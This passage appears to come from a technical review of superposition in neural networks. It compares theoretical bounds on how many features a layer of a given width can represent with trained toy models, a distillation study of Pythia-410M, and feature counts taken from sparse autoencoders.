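This permits far more features than dimensions when k is small. With ten active features among a million and ε = ½, the width is about 22,000. In the running example, k² log n is 115,000, or 1.8 million with the constant for ε = ½. Giving each of the 100,000 features its own dimension takes a width of only 100,000 and causes no errors, so the guarantee permits no superposition there. With p fixed, k² log n grows faster than n², so adding features makes this worse. Garg and colleagues have in mind a different regime, where k is about log n.

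The necessary width is harder to prove because a readout can work even when the directions are crowded. Garg and colleagues give an example where the columns of A are nearly parallel to one another, as are the columns of B, and the readout still works. They add one shared vector to every column of A and a second shared vector to every column of B. The second vector is nearly perpendicular to the first and to all the other vectors. The proof therefore has to use the matrix BᵀA, whose rank is at most m.

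1. A theorem by Alon states that a matrix with ones on the diagonal and small entries elsewhere must have high rank. If m is too small, any group of n/(4k + 1) features therefore contains a pair in which one feature's probe responds to the other by more than ε/k.
2. Connect every such pair in a graph. Turán's theorem, which limits how many edges a graph can have without containing a large fully connected group, then implies that the interfering pairs are numerous. Some probe must respond this strongly to at least 2k other features.
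3. At least k of those responses have the same sign. An input with just those k features active produces an error above ε.

The last step again uses the bad input from the worst case. Garg and colleagues extend the bound to binary features with a bias and any increasing activation function, because a ReLU output that is positive for exactly the right inputs implies a linear probe with a threshold. The bound also agrees with the k² scaling of equiangular tight frames, because such a frame can hold at most about m²/2 directions, which keeps log(n/k) within a constant factor of log k.

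The lower bound does not apply to the running example. It requires ε > k^1.5 · √5/√n, so ε would have to exceed 7 here, although the features never exceed 1. The version for binary features assumes only k < √n, which the example satisfies, but the step that applies Alon's theorem requires n above about 4k³, which is four million here.

A cruder argument does cover it. Divide each row of BᵀA by its diagonal entry, which is at least 1 − ε. A version of the Welch bound that Borobia and colleagues prove for such matrices implies that in some row the squares of the other entries add up to at least n/m − 1. Accuracy on all k-sparse inputs means that the k largest of these entries add up to less than t = ε/(1 − ε) in size. When n > k², the squares in the row then total at most nt²/k², and therefore

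m ≥ n/(1 + nt²/k²)

In the example, this is 9,100 at ε = ½ and 89,000 at ε = 0.1. So a linear readout accurate to 0.1 on every 100-sparse input allows barely more than one feature per dimension, whichever probes are used.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) uses the result of Garg and colleagues to argue against linear probes. For a million features with 100 active, it puts the required width at about 920 for nonlinear recovery and 20,000 for linear recovery. Both numbers come from setting the unknown constants to 1, and the theorem's condition on ε fails here too, since it requires ε above 2.2. The cruder bound gives 9,900 at ε = ½ and about 450,000 at ε = 0.1, so the gap between linear and nonlinear recovery is real for worst-case guarantees, but it is much smaller for typical inputs. A single threshold per feature would recover the whole pattern at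 a width of about 6,900 by the Gaussian calculation, and the limiting width for partial recovery is about 1,800.

### Explained variance with a power readout

A squared-error criterion suits the toy model better than exact recovery does, but the only theorems with matching bounds for it replace the ReLU with a power. The power readout of Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner is x̂_i = (w_i·h)^q, where q is an odd whole number. Raising a reading to the power q shrinks small readings far more than large ones. With q = 3, a crosstalk reading of 0.1 becomes 0.001 while a reading of 1 stays at 1, so the power does some of the work of a threshold. The active values are symmetric about zero. Provided that n > m^q and m is large enough, the most variance V that any W can explain satisfies, up to constants that depend on q and on the distribution of the values,

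min(p m^q, m p^(1/q)) ≤ V ≤ min(p m^q, m)

A linear readout, or one that gives each stored feature its own dimension, explains only about pm.

The upper bound p m^q holds because (w_i·h)^q is an inner product between two vectors with m^q entries. One lists all products of q entries of w_i, and the other lists the same products for h. A power readout is therefore a linear readout of the second vector. Each independent direction in that vector can explain at most about p of variance, which is one feature's worth, so the whole readout explains at most m^q features' worth.

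Reaching this bound takes about m^q features whose overlaps are all of order 1/√m. Random directions fall short by a logarithmic factor, so Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner use a construction from finite fields. When one of these features is active, its squared leak into each other output is of order (1/√m)^(2q) = m^(−q). There are about m^q other outputs, so the total squared leak is of constant order. Scaling down all the outputs then recovers a constant fraction of each feature's variance, even after subtracting the error from the leak.

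This works only while active features rarely coincide, which means p is below about m^(−q), so that on average fewer than one of the represented features is active at a time. With m = 10 and q = 3, the layer can hold on the order of 1,000 features at p = 0.001, and making the features rarer does not increase that number. This is a milder version of the case where two dimensions can hold any number of features because exactly one is active.

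At larger p several features are active together, and the lower bound uses fewer directions, about

r = (m/p) · p^(1/q)

The crosstalk estimate gives the same expression. The crosstalk variance is about pr/m, which the power activation turns into a leak of about (pr/m)^q on each absent output. There are about 1/p absent features for every active one, so the total leak stays below the signal if pr/m is at most p^(1/q). When p is very small, a ReLU with a bias suppresses noise more strongly than a fixed power. Its leak falls exponentially as the threshold rises, so pr/m only has to shrink like 1/log(1/p).

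The O(m) limit on any decoder is larger than m p^(1/q) by a factor of p^(−1/q), which is 10 at q = 3 and p = 0.001. The capacity formula corresponds to V of order m/log(1/p), which lies between the two at small p, so the theorem neither confirms nor rules out a logarithmic factor. The crosstalk argument suggests that the lower bound is closer to the truth for a fixed power, but nobody has proved this. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner optimised W numerically for q = 3, n = 6,000 and widths of 10 and 15. The explained variance grew in proportion to p at small p, as the theorem requires, and they describe the results at larger p as ambiguous.

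The condition n > m^q also excludes the running example, where q = 3 would limit the width to 46. At that width the total variance is 100 in units of one active feature, and the bounds place V between 4.6 and 46, ignoring constants. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner also doubt that gradient descent would find directions as structured as those in their proof.

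## Trained toy models compared with the formula

The crosstalk estimate assumes that a model arranges its directions almost as well as possible. Gradient descent may not find such an arrangement, so researchers have trained toy models and counted the features they represent. The largest experiment had 400 features in 2022 and 65,536 in 2026, but only the most recent set of experiments measured a critical width.

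### Dimensions per feature in small models

Elhage and colleagues trained the ReLU model on n = 400 equally important features with a width of m = 30. They varied the activation probability and measured

D* = m / ‖W‖²

where ‖W‖² is the sum of the squared lengths of all n directions. This sum roughly counts the represented features, so D* is the number of dimensions per feature. They plotted D* against 1/p.

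The number of represented features grows as features become rarer, but D* falls unevenly, with plateaus at 1 and 1/2. The plateau at 1/2 occurs because the model arranges features in antipodal pairs over a wide range of p.

The formula makes a prediction for the same quantity, p log(1/p) dimensions per feature. The table gives it for this experiment.

| p | Active features, k = 400p | Formula's dimensions per feature | Features the formula fits into m = 30 |
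|---|---|---|---|
| 0.37 | 147 | 0.37 | 82 |
| 0.2 | 80 | 0.32 | 93 |
| 0.1 | 40 | 0.23 | 130 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 0.15 | 200 |
| 0.02 | 8 | 0.078 | 383 |
| 0.01 | 4 | 0.046 | 651 (only 400 exist) |

Both plateaus lie outside the formula's range. Since p log(1/p) never exceeds 1/e, or about 0.37, the formula always gives at least 2.7 features per dimension, while antipodal pairs give 2. In the formula, the number of features also grows by more than half as p falls from 0.3 to 0.1, whereas on a plateau it hardly changes.

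To see what lies beneath the curve, Elhage and colleagues computed a dimensionality for each feature:

D_i = ‖w_i‖² / Σ_j (ŵ_i·w_j)²

Here ŵ_i is w_i rescaled to length one, and the sum includes feature i itself. A feature in an antipodal pair has D_i = 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. The values cluster at a few fractions, each belonging to a regular shape: 3/4 for a tetrahedron, 2/3 for a triangle, 2/5 for a pentagon and 3/8 for a square antiprism (two squares, one twisted against the other). "Toy Models of Superposition" reports that the dimensionalities of all the features add up to m when the model packs them efficiently, so 30 dimensions hold 60 features in pairs, 75 in pentagons and 80 in square antiprisms. Even 3/8 is slightly above 1/e, so every shape on this list holds fewer features per dimension than the formula gives at any p.

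The mismatch is unsurprising because the crosstalk estimate treats the interference on a feature as a sum of many small contributions. In these small models, the shapes occupy perpendicular subspaces, so a feature in a pentagon receives interference from only four others. At p = 0.01, at least one member of a given pentagon is active on 4.9% of inputs, and two or more are active on only 0.1%. When any member is active, it is usually the only one, and a bias can cancel the interference it causes exactly. Elhage and colleagues make a similar point by splitting the loss by the number of active features. As p approaches zero, inputs with one active feature dominate the loss, and negative overlaps add nothing to the loss on those inputs.

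The experiment is also too small to have both many active features and a large log(1/p), which the crosstalk estimate needs. According to the formula, all 400 features fit once p falls below about 0.019, so a comparison can only use p between 0.019 and 0.37. As p falls through this range, log(1/p) rises only from 1 to 4, and at p = 0.019 about eight features are active at a time.

D* has another problem at high sparsity, where the model lengthens its directions to offset the bias. For a pentagon to return a single active feature exactly, its directions need a squared length of 1.45. The five features then contribute 7.2 to ‖W‖², so D* would be 0.28. Each feature would still have a dimensionality of 2/5, because D_i does not change when all directions grow by the same factor. A fall in D* at high sparsity can therefore come from longer directions as well as from additional features.

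These models do support one part of the formula, that capacity at fixed p is linear in the width m. Elhage and colleagues report that doubling m doubles the number of features learned, and that n hardly matters as long as it is much larger than m. But any arrangement in small perpendicular blocks would give this result, since doubling the width makes room for twice as many blocks. The result therefore doesn't show how capacity depends on p.

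### Loss curves up to 8,192 features

Cowsik and colleagues trained larger models, with up to 8,192 features and separate matrices for encoding and reading. They drew active values uniformly from [0, 1] and trained with Adam, a standard variant of gradient descent, on batches of 1,024 inputs. They stopped training once the average loss over 100 batches was no lower than over the previous 100. They measured the loss as a function of m/n but did not count represented features.

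The ReLU model's loss drops steeply as m/n increases from zero, and it stays below the best linear model's loss until m/n is close to 1. The drop is steeper for smaller p. When p is close to zero, nearly all of the drop happens while m/n is also close to zero.

The formula predicts a drop of this kind. It puts the critical width at m/n = p log(1/p), which is 0.23 at p = 0.1, 0.046 at p = 0.01 and 0.007 at p = 0.001. On an axis from 0 to 1, the last value is hard to distinguish from zero. However, m/n = p, without the logarithm, would produce a similar plot, so the steep drop is only weak evidence for the formula.

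Cowsik and colleagues kept their hand-built matrix fixed, fitted only an output scale and a bias, and got essentially the same loss curve as the trained models. The hand-built matrix has the least crosstalk variance possible for its width, which suggests that the trained models also came close to this minimum.

In a model with n = 512 and p = 0.045, they found that features had a weight of 1.29 ± 0.01 on their own outputs and a bias of −0.18 ± 0.01. This readout silences an active feature only if its value is below about 0.14. The crosstalk calculation predicts a threshold of 0.6 to 0.7 at the critical width, so this model was probably well above that width. As n grew from 128 to 8,192, weights, biases and crosstalk varied less between features.

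### The critical width at 10,000 features

Guo and colleagues ran the most direct test of the formula. Their main experiments used n = 10,000, with the same importance and activation probability for all features and active values uniform on [0, 2]. Each run lasted 30,000 steps of Adam, with a fresh batch of 10,000 inputs at every step. The directions started as random unit vectors and the biases at zero. Extending a run to 50,000 steps did not change the results. Ten random seeds gave nearly identical losses and feature counts.

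At k = 50 and a small width, the features split into two groups, although nothing in the data distinguishes them. Directions in the first group have nearly zero length, while those in the second have almost equal lengths of order 1. The biases form the same two groups. As the width grows, features move from the first group to the second. Above the critical width m*, all feature directions have about the same length.

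The number of represented features is measured by the participation ratio r, the length-based formula given earlier. As m increases, r/n rises continuously to 1. At every width, r is greater than m, as the antipodal-pair argument predicts.

At k = 50 the formula gives 50 × log 200 = 265, about a quarter below 350, the smallest width that Guo and colleagues treat as full representation. The small-p limit with clipping gave 344, and the numerical calculation, repeated here for p = 0.005, gives about 340. Both are close to 350, but some of the agreement may be luck. The true transition could be at a smaller width, since 350 is only an upper estimate, and because the optimum is shallow, a trained model could represent somewhat more or fewer features than the calculation predicts. At a width of 265, the calculation predicts that the model represents 78% of the features.

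At the transition the model holds 10,000/350 ≈ 29 features per dimension, and Guo and colleagues find that r/m peaks there. Above m* the ratio has to fall, because r has reached n and cannot grow. Below m* the ratio rises with m, whereas their asymptotic formula predicts a constant ratio, with capacity exactly linear in the width. They point out that this prediction requires log(n/k) to be larger than any experiment can reach.

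Variation in the number of active features probably contributes too. At a width of 34, one tenth of the critical width, the model has room for about 1,000 features, of which only five are active on average. The number active varies by about 45% from input to input, and the resulting variation in crosstalk makes extra features less worthwhile. If the number of active features did not vary, the crosstalk calculation would give the same r/m at every width below m*.

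To test the scaling, Guo and colleagues varied k with n fixed at 10,000 and mapped r/n for each combination of k and width m. The width needed for full representation increases with k. Dividing each width by k log(n/k) makes the critical points for different k line up. Their numerical approximation, which accounts for variation in the number of active features, also follows the boundary of full representation in the unscaled map.

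### Loss on either side of the transition

Below m*, the loss depends mainly on the features that the model ignores. It grows in proportion to k and declines slowly as the width m increases. Above m*, it grows roughly as k² and falls roughly as 1/m. Guo and colleagues observe this change of slope at about the same width as the change in r.

The crosstalk calculation reproduces the shape of the curve at k = 50. At the critical width, m* = 340, the model represents every feature but leaves 53% of their second moment unexplained. At a width of 680 it leaves 25% unexplained, so doubling the width roughly halves the loss, as the 1/m law predicts. The law starts to hold immediately above m*.

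The bend in the loss curve does not by itself show that a model has started or stopped ignoring features. Guo and colleagues trained two restricted versions of the model that cannot ignore some features while keeping others. The first forces all directions to have the same length but lets their angles change. The second keeps the initial random directions and trains only a shared length and a shared bias. Both loss curves follow the same trend as the original model's and bend similarly. Above m*, the first version has almost the same loss, length and bias as the original.

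The loss curves are similar because ignoring features reduces the loss only a little. At half the critical width, the calculated loss is 76% of the zero-width loss for a model that represents half the features and 83% for a model that represents all of them equally. A loss curve is therefore a weak test of how many features a model represents, and this applies to the match that Cowsik and colleagues found with their hand-built matrix.

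The two papers still seem to disagree about the weights. Cowsik and colleagues report that differences between features shrink with n at every combination of p and m/n, including those where Guo and colleagues would expect two groups. The stopping rule Cowsik and colleagues used is one possible reason. With 80 active features per input, random variation between batches could hide an improvement of less than about 0.05% per 100 steps, so training may stop before the features finish slowly separating into groups. Their use of separate matrices for encoding and reading could also matter. Nobody has tested either explanation.

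### Features with unequal frequencies

Features in real data differ widely in frequency. Guo and colleagues model this by making the probability of the i-th most frequent feature proportional to i^(−α), scaled to keep k fixed. At α = 0, all features are equally frequent. At α = 0.2 and n = 10,000, the most frequent feature is active about five times as often as the average feature, and the rarest about 0.8 times as often.

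In the trained models, raising α delays the transition and lowers the loss, in line with the crosstalk analysis.

Elhage and colleagues ran a smaller experiment with five features in two dimensions. When all five have p = 0.05, their directions form a regular pentagon. Making one feature more frequent pushes the other four away from it, and making it rarer lets them move closer. If it becomes rare enough, its vector shrinks to zero and the other four form two antipodal pairs.

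At n = 10,000, more frequent features have higher leverage scores, meaning that they occupy a larger share of the m dimensions. They also have shorter directions and smaller negative biases. Guo and colleagues' expansion around equal frequencies predicts the sign of all three changes but overestimates their size. This is expected, since the expansion assumes small differences in frequency and the most frequent feature is five times as active as the average.

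The transition becomes harder to define as frequencies become more uneven. Guo and colleagues see two groups of lengths for α up to about 1. At α = 2 the lengths vary continuously from the most frequent feature to the rarest, and no width separates partial from full representation. They could test such large values of α only at k = 1, because the most frequent feature's probability would otherwise exceed 1.

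How much wider does the layer need to be? The crosstalk argument gives a rough upper limit if frequent and rare features receive the same crosstalk. A rare feature contributes little crosstalk to the others, in proportion to how little it is worth, so rarity mainly affects the threshold it needs. The critical width should then grow by no more than the ratio of log(1/p) for the rarest feature to log(1/p) for the average one. For n = 10,000 and k = 10, that is 3% at α = 0.2 and 33% at α = 1. Trained models give rare features less space, so the limit may be too low for them. (It also does not apply to models so uneven that they have no transition.)

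Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied how unequal feature frequencies affect the loss. They used 1,000 features, with an average of one active, and widths m from 10 to 100. Feature frequency fell with rank as a power law with exponent α. When the model represents nearly all features, the loss falls as 1/m if the frequencies are fairly even, and faster, with an exponent close to 2(α − 1), if they are strongly skewed. They suggest that the model gives the roughly m²/2 most frequent features small and nearly equal overlaps, so most of the loss comes from rarer ones. If the model represents only about m features, the loss depends on the total frequency of the ignored ones and, for α above 1, falls as a power of m with an exponent of about α − 1.

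### Counts that depend on training and on the measure

Liu and colleagues also found that weight decay, which shrinks all weights slightly at each training step, can greatly change the number of represented features. They compared it with a reversed version that pushes the length of every direction towards 1, and counted a feature as represented if its direction was longer than 1/2. The models represented roughly m of the 1,000 features with strong weight decay, and nearly all of them with weak or reversed weight decay.

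At one active feature on average, the formula gives a critical width of about 7 for n = 1,000, though it is only a rough guide with so few active features. Every model in the sweep was therefore wide enough to hold all the features, but at m = 10, models with the same n, m and p represented anywhere from about 10 to almost 1,000. The formula describes the minimum of the reconstruction error without any penalty on the weights, so this variation does not contradict it. The models that represented nearly all features also had much lower losses. But developers often train real networks with weight decay, which the formula does not include.

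The number of features counted by length also depends on the cutoff. In the models that represent nearly all features by the 1/2 criterion, Liu and colleagues find only about m²/2 directions longer than 1. At a width of 10, a cutoff of 1 therefore gives about 50 features instead of almost 1,000, and capacity would appear to grow as the square of the width. The longer directions tend to belong to the more frequent features, whereas Guo and colleagues find that frequent features have shorter directions once the model represents every feature. The two results need not conflict, because the settings differ in several ways, including the reversed weight decay.

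The measures agree if all represented features have length 1 and all others have length 0. They differ in less clear cases, such as when 500 of 1,000 features have length 1 and the other 500 have length 0.4.

| Measure | Features counted |
|---|---|
| Squared lengths added together, as Elhage and colleagues do | 580 |
| Lengths above 1/2, as Liu and colleagues do | 500 |
| Participation ratio, as Guo and colleagues do | 656 |

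The participation ratio does not change when all directions lengthen by the same factor, which matters near the critical width. At k = 50, the crosstalk calculation gives the represented features a squared length of 1.5 to 1.6 there, so adding squared lengths would overstate their number by 50 to 60%. But the participation ratio measures only how evenly the lengths are distributed. If all 10,000 directions had a length of 0.01, it would still be 10,000, although the readout would recover almost nothing. It can also stay below n when the model represents every feature but gives them different lengths, as happens with unequal frequencies. A 10% spread in the squared lengths lowers it by 1%. Guo and colleagues avoid some of these problems by also looking at the distribution of lengths.

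None of the three measures takes into account how well the readout recovers a feature.

### What training can miss

A stable result across random seeds does not prove that training found the lowest loss. Guo and colleagues started every seed from random unit-length directions, so all the seeds may lead to the same kind of solution. In earlier work on small models with only two hidden dimensions, Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the fit with the lowest loss, because gradient descent often settled on a worse shape. They found the problem less severe with three dimensions, and no comparable failures are known at n = 10,000.

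The best output for an ignored feature is its average value, which requires a small positive bias, but Guo and colleagues find that the biases of these features usually settle at negative values. Once the output is zero on every input, the gradient on the bias vanishes, so training cannot move it back. The resulting extra loss is negligible. But if the model drops a feature early in training, the same mechanism could keep that feature from regaining a direction, and the measured critical width would then be too large. Starting some runs with most features already at length zero, or widening a trained model and continuing to train it, would show how much the outcome depends on the starting point. The close match between 350 and 340 suggests that any such error is small at k = 50.

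Comparing the trained loss with a calculated one is also an incomplete check. Above m*, the Gaussian approximation comes close to the trained loss, but it assumes evenly spread directions, so a more structured arrangement could still have a lower loss. Basu Roy Chowdhury and Weiner used finite fields to construct a structured arrangement for a different readout, but they doubted that gradient descent would find it.

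### How well the experiments test the logarithm

The dependence on k is much easier to test than the logarithm. Between k = 10 and k = 64, two of the values that Guo and colleagues use at n = 10,000, k grows by a factor of 6.4 while log(n/k) falls from 6.9 to 5.1. If the critical width m* were proportional to k, m*/(k log(n/k)) would differ by 37% between these two values, which a careful measurement should detect. But a power law, with m* proportional to k^0.83, would give the same ratio between the two ends as k log(n/k) and would be difficult to distinguish from it in between. Guo and colleagues state that they extract only the trend of m* from their maps and do not locate the critical point precisely.

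The constant in front of the formula has only a small effect on the comparison. In the numerical crosstalk calculation, it rises 5%, from 1.28 at p = 0.005 to 1.34 at p = 0.001, while the logarithm rises 30%. A wider range of p would separate the logarithm from a power law more clearly. Keeping 50 features active at p = 0.0001 would require n = 500,000 and a width of roughly 600, or about 300 million weights. The largest models in these sweeps have 65,536 features, and fewer than seven of them would be active at a time at p = 0.0001. As in the small models, that is too few for the crosstalk estimate to apply.

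Guo and colleagues provide some evidence about the loss at larger n. They trained the equal-length version at several sizes, holding p and m/n fixed, and extrapolated the loss to infinite n. The extrapolated losses converge to the crosstalk prediction as p decreases. When they rescale the width by k log(n/k) and the loss by k/n, the curves for different p line up at small widths. This supports a capacity linear in m at fixed p, but only indirectly, because the equal-length version represents every feature by construction and so has no critical width.

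### Features that occur together

Nearly all of these runs use independent features. Guo and colleagues trained models on the correlated but interchangeable features described earlier, where only the spread of the active count changes. With n = 10,000 and k = 20, the active count has a variance of 20 for independent features, and their runs covered variances up to 200. The transition remained, and the critical width increased with the variance, as the crosstalk argument predicts. At a width of 500, well above the transition, the loss grew almost linearly with the variance. Below the transition the loss hardly changed, since most of it came from ignored features, whose error depends only on how often each is active.

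Features in language tend to co-occur in groups, such as the features of legal text or of computer code. A model could place features in the same group at right angles to one another and let them overlap with features from other groups. It could also use the correlation to improve reconstruction, as *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* describes in some settings. Interchangeable features allow neither, because every pair co-occurs equally often. These toy models therefore cannot show whether correlations in real data raise or lower the width that a model needs.

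## Capacity formulas applied to language models

In a toy model the experimenter chooses the number of features, n, and the probability that each is active, p, but in a language model researchers have to estimate both before they can apply the capacity formula. They usually use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns to write a layer's activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a long learned dictionary. The directions are called latents, and a training penalty limits how many are used at once. Researchers estimate n as the number of latents that ever fire, k as the average number that fire on one token, and p as k/n. The formula then gives a critical width of k log(n/k).

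### Distilling Pythia-410M into narrower students

The most direct application so far is to distillation, in which a small "student" network learns to reproduce the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Students below a certain size stop improving at a nonzero loss. *Geometric Limits of Knowledge Distillation* (Sarkar and Deka, 2026) attributes this floor to the student's width. By the capacity formula, each dimension holds g = 1/(p log(1/p)) features, so a student of width m keeps the teacher's m·g most important features and permanently loses the rest. The predicted floor is the total importance of the lost features. The paper presents this as a theorem, assuming that the teacher's features are sparse, the student allocates its width in order of importance, and the hidden layer is the main bottleneck. The theorem takes g from compressed sensing with a constant of 1, which nobody has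 proved for this setting, so the floor is better treated as an estimate than a strict lower bound.

Their first test used the toy model in 48 configurations, with 10, 20 or 40 features, four teacher widths from 3 to 10, and activation probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.05 and 0.01. For each configuration, they trained students of every width up to the teacher's, with 20 random seeds. Across 140 data points, the predicted and measured floors had a correlation of 0.93. A version of the formula with one feature per dimension did no better than predicting the mean (R² = −0.04).

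The correlation shows that the formula ranks the students well, but Sarkar and Deka also report a mean absolute percentage error of 93.9%, so the average error was nearly as large as the floor itself. The formula gives a nonzero floor for 140 of the 312 students in the design, and these are presumably the points behind the correlation. Only four of them have p = 0.01, so the test mostly covers p between 0.05 and 0.2, with at most eight features active on average. It also compares the formula with only one alternative.

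The language-model experiment used sparse autoencoders with 32,768 latents, trained on three layers of Pythia-410M, an open model with 24 layers of width 1,024. A latent counted as a feature if it fired on more than one token in 100,000.

| Layer | Features n | Active count k | Features per dimension, g | Critical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 31,006 | 234.9 | 27.0 | 1,147 |
| 12 | 28,665 | 218.3 | 26.9 | 1,065 |
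| 16 | 29,169 | 249.0 | 24.6 | 1,186 |

All three critical widths exceed 1,024, which Sarkar and Deka take as confirmation that the teacher is in superposition, but having 28 times as many features as dimensions would already show that. A critical width above the layer's own width implies the stronger conclusion that the layer is too narrow for its features, which is odd because the autoencoder found those features in that layer. A gap of 4% means little, though, because the constant is uncertain. With the prefactor of about 1.3 from the crosstalk calculation for uniform active values, the critical width at layer 12 would be nearly 1,400.

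They then distilled the teacher into five students with the same depth but different widths, training each for 30,000 steps. The loss is the divergence between the student's and the teacher's output probabilities. The predictions use the layer 12 measurements.

| Student width | Features kept, by the formula | Predicted floor | Measured loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 3,446 | 0.0795 | 1.320 |
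| 256 | 6,892 | 0.0400 | 1.008 |
| 512 | 13,784 | 0.0111 | 0.733 |
| 768 | 20,676 | 0.0016 | 0.652 |
| 1,024 | 27,568 | 0.0001 | 0.586 |

The two loss columns have different units, so Sarkar and Deka fit a straight line between them:

measured loss = 8.97 × predicted floor + 0.623

The fit has R² = 0.993. Without the constant, R² falls to −1.98, because the formula then predicts almost no loss for the student as wide as its teacher, whose actual loss is 0.586. They interpret the constant as a baseline loss that width does not affect and that only a different training objective or depth could lower.

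### Whether the fit tests the logarithm

All five students have the same n and p, so g is 26.9 for each. The logarithm enters the formula only through g, which sets how far down the list of features each student gets. Testing how the formula depends on p would require teachers or layers with clearly different sparsity, but the three layers have nearly the same p.

The fit does not determine g either. If the capacity were half as large, a student of width 256 would keep the 3,446 features that the formula gives for width 128, so the published floors can be reused for the students of width 256, 512 and 1,024. A straight-line fit to these three students has R² = 0.993 with half the capacity and 0.994 with the original capacity. Doubling the capacity, however, lowers R² over all five students to 0.91. The losses are therefore weak evidence against a much larger capacity, but they cannot distinguish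 27 features per dimension from 13.

Simple decreasing functions of width fit just as well. A straight line in 1/√m, which contains no feature counts at all, gives R² = 0.998 for the same five losses. Sarkar and Deka themselves report a power law,

loss = 11.6 · m^(−0.47) + 0.13

also with R² = 0.998. Its constant is less than a quarter of the baseline in the other fit, so the two fits disagree about how much loss would remain in a very wide student. The feature-based prediction also falls too fast. At a width of 768 the measured loss is 0.066 above that of the widest student, but the fitted formula accounts for only 0.014 of it.

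Every student is narrower than the critical width of 1,065, so the experiment could not have shown a transition there. Besides storing less than the teacher, the narrow students can also compute less. The student with a width of 128 has 18 million parameters, compared with 405 million for the widest, and some of its loss may come from having far less capacity to compute with the features it keeps. It also had not quite finished learning, since 10,000 extra steps lowered its loss by 2.8%.

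Sarkar and Deka tested the students' internal representations with linear classifiers for six broad properties, such as "is French" and "is legal text". Accuracy changed by only 1.27 percentage points on average, even in the student that was predicted to lose 88% of the teacher's features. They suggest that each broad property depends on hundreds of fine-grained features, and that enough of these survive. This is plausible, but accuracy would also have barely changed if the student had lost few features. A more informative experiment, which they leave to future work, would check whether individual latents disappear in the predicted order as the student narrows.

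### Loss that falls as 1/m

The shape of the loss curve might reveal a critical width without any feature counts, because the toy model's loss falls as 1/m only above it. Liu and colleagues measured the loss of four open model families (OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia), with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, on four text datasets. They fitted

loss = C/m^a + constant

with one C and one exponent a for all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 pairs of family and dataset, which allows for the unpredictability of the text. The exponent came out at 0.91 ± 0.04. For DeepMind's Chinchilla models they inferred an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

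To connect this to superposition, they treat every token in the vocabulary as a feature. Its direction is the corresponding row of the output matrix, which turns the final hidden vector into a score for each token. Every row has a nonzero length, although there are more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions. The mean squared overlap between rows falls roughly as 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions. Token frequencies fall roughly as one over rank. In their toy model, if a layer represented only m features with such frequencies, its loss would hardly fall with width. A loss that falls with width with an exponent near 1 therefore favors the regime in which every token has a direction.

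For tokens, this does place the models far above a critical width. Only one token comes next, so k = 1 and the formula gives a critical width of log 50,000, or about 11. The formula is only a rough guide at k = 1, but the smallest model is more than 40 times wider than this. The output matrix gives no information about the features inside a layer, where k may be in the hundreds.

The exponent does not settle the question for those features. Wider models are also deeper and have many more parameters (the count grows as about m^2.5), so the falling loss could come from better computation as well as lower crosstalk. Liu and colleagues acknowledge a second loss from processing in the transformer layers, and argue that a well-proportioned model balances the two. If so, both losses would fall at a similar rate, and their sum would still fall roughly as 1/m.

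The distillation result is also in some tension with the losses reported by Liu and colleagues. If a Pythia model needs a width of about 1,065 to represent its features, then the smallest Pythia model, with a width of 512, should be below the transition and have a flatter loss curve. Liu and colleagues instead find that the losses within each family lie close to a straight line in 1/m. But a smaller model may use fewer features, and a fit with one shared exponent is not designed to find a bend.

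### How the autoencoder affects the inferred capacity

The estimates of n and p depend on the autoencoder's settings. A stronger penalty makes fewer latents fire on each token. A larger dictionary lets the autoencoder split a feature such as "legal text" into "contracts" and "court rulings", each of which fires less often. Both changes lower p, but they have opposite effects on the critical width. The table starts from the layer 12 measurements.

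| Change to the estimate | n | k | p | Features per dimension | Critical width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28,665 | 218 | 0.0076 | 27 | 1,065 |
| Half as many latents active | 28,665 | 109 | 0.0038 | 47 | 608 |
| Each latent split in two | 57,330 | 218 | 0.0038 | 47 | 1,216 |
| Latents merged in pairs | 14,333 | 218 | 0.0152 | 16 | 913 |

Halving p raises the inferred capacity from 27 to 47 features per dimension, whether the autoencoder uses fewer latents at a time or splits them. Capacity does not quite double because log(1/p) grows from 4.9 to 5.6. But the critical width falls by 43% if the autoencoder uses fewer latents at a time and rises by 14% if it splits them. A teacher of width 1,024 would then have plenty of room in the first case and too little in the second, although its weights are the same.

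The number of active latents matters most because the critical width is nearly proportional to it. At layer 8, Sarkar and Deka list an average of 234.9 active latents in one place and about 7,400 in another. The larger count would put the critical width near 10,600 instead of 1,147, and their claim that the three layers agree depends on the smaller count.

Good scores on standard tests do not show which dictionary is right. Shi and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which sparse autoencoders whose directions stayed close to their random initial values scored close to fully trained ones on several evaluations.

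### Effective feature counts

Bereska and colleagues use a count that gives little weight to latents that rarely fire. They take the exponential of their entropy, the one based on shares of total activation, and call it F, the number of effective features. When a few latents dominate, F is much smaller than the number of latents. In an early feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, 21,000 latents fire at least sometimes but F is 5,600. (Elsewhere they give a peak of 10,000 for the same layer, or about 20 per neuron.)

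When features fire with unequal frequencies, the capacity formula's pn log(1/p) becomes the sum of p_i log(1/p_i) over the features. If the effective count F is computed from each feature's share of all firings, this sum is exactly k log(F/k), which is the equal-frequency formula with F in place of n. Bereska and colleagues compute the shares from how strongly latents fire as well as how often, which gives the same F if all latents have the same average strength when active. For k = 100, replacing 21,000 latents with 5,600 effective ones lowers the result from about 535 to about 400.

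This smaller width reflects the information needed to describe which features are active. Unequal frequencies reduce it, but in trained toy models they increase the width at which a ReLU model gives every feature a direction. An estimate for a real layer therefore has to specify which of the two widths it refers to.

The effective count partly addresses the concern about dictionary size. Bereska and colleagues trained small networks on a parity task and varied the dictionary from half the layer's width to 16 times it. F levelled off as the dictionary grew when the penalty was at least 0.1, but kept growing when it was 0.01. A stable count is possible on a simple task, but it depends on the choice of penalty, and a penalty of 10 suppressed the features altogether. Bereska and colleagues recommend comparing networks under identical settings and not reading F as a literal number of features.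 Such comparisons are enough for many purposes, but the capacity formula needs the literal number.

### Whether layers are near their limit

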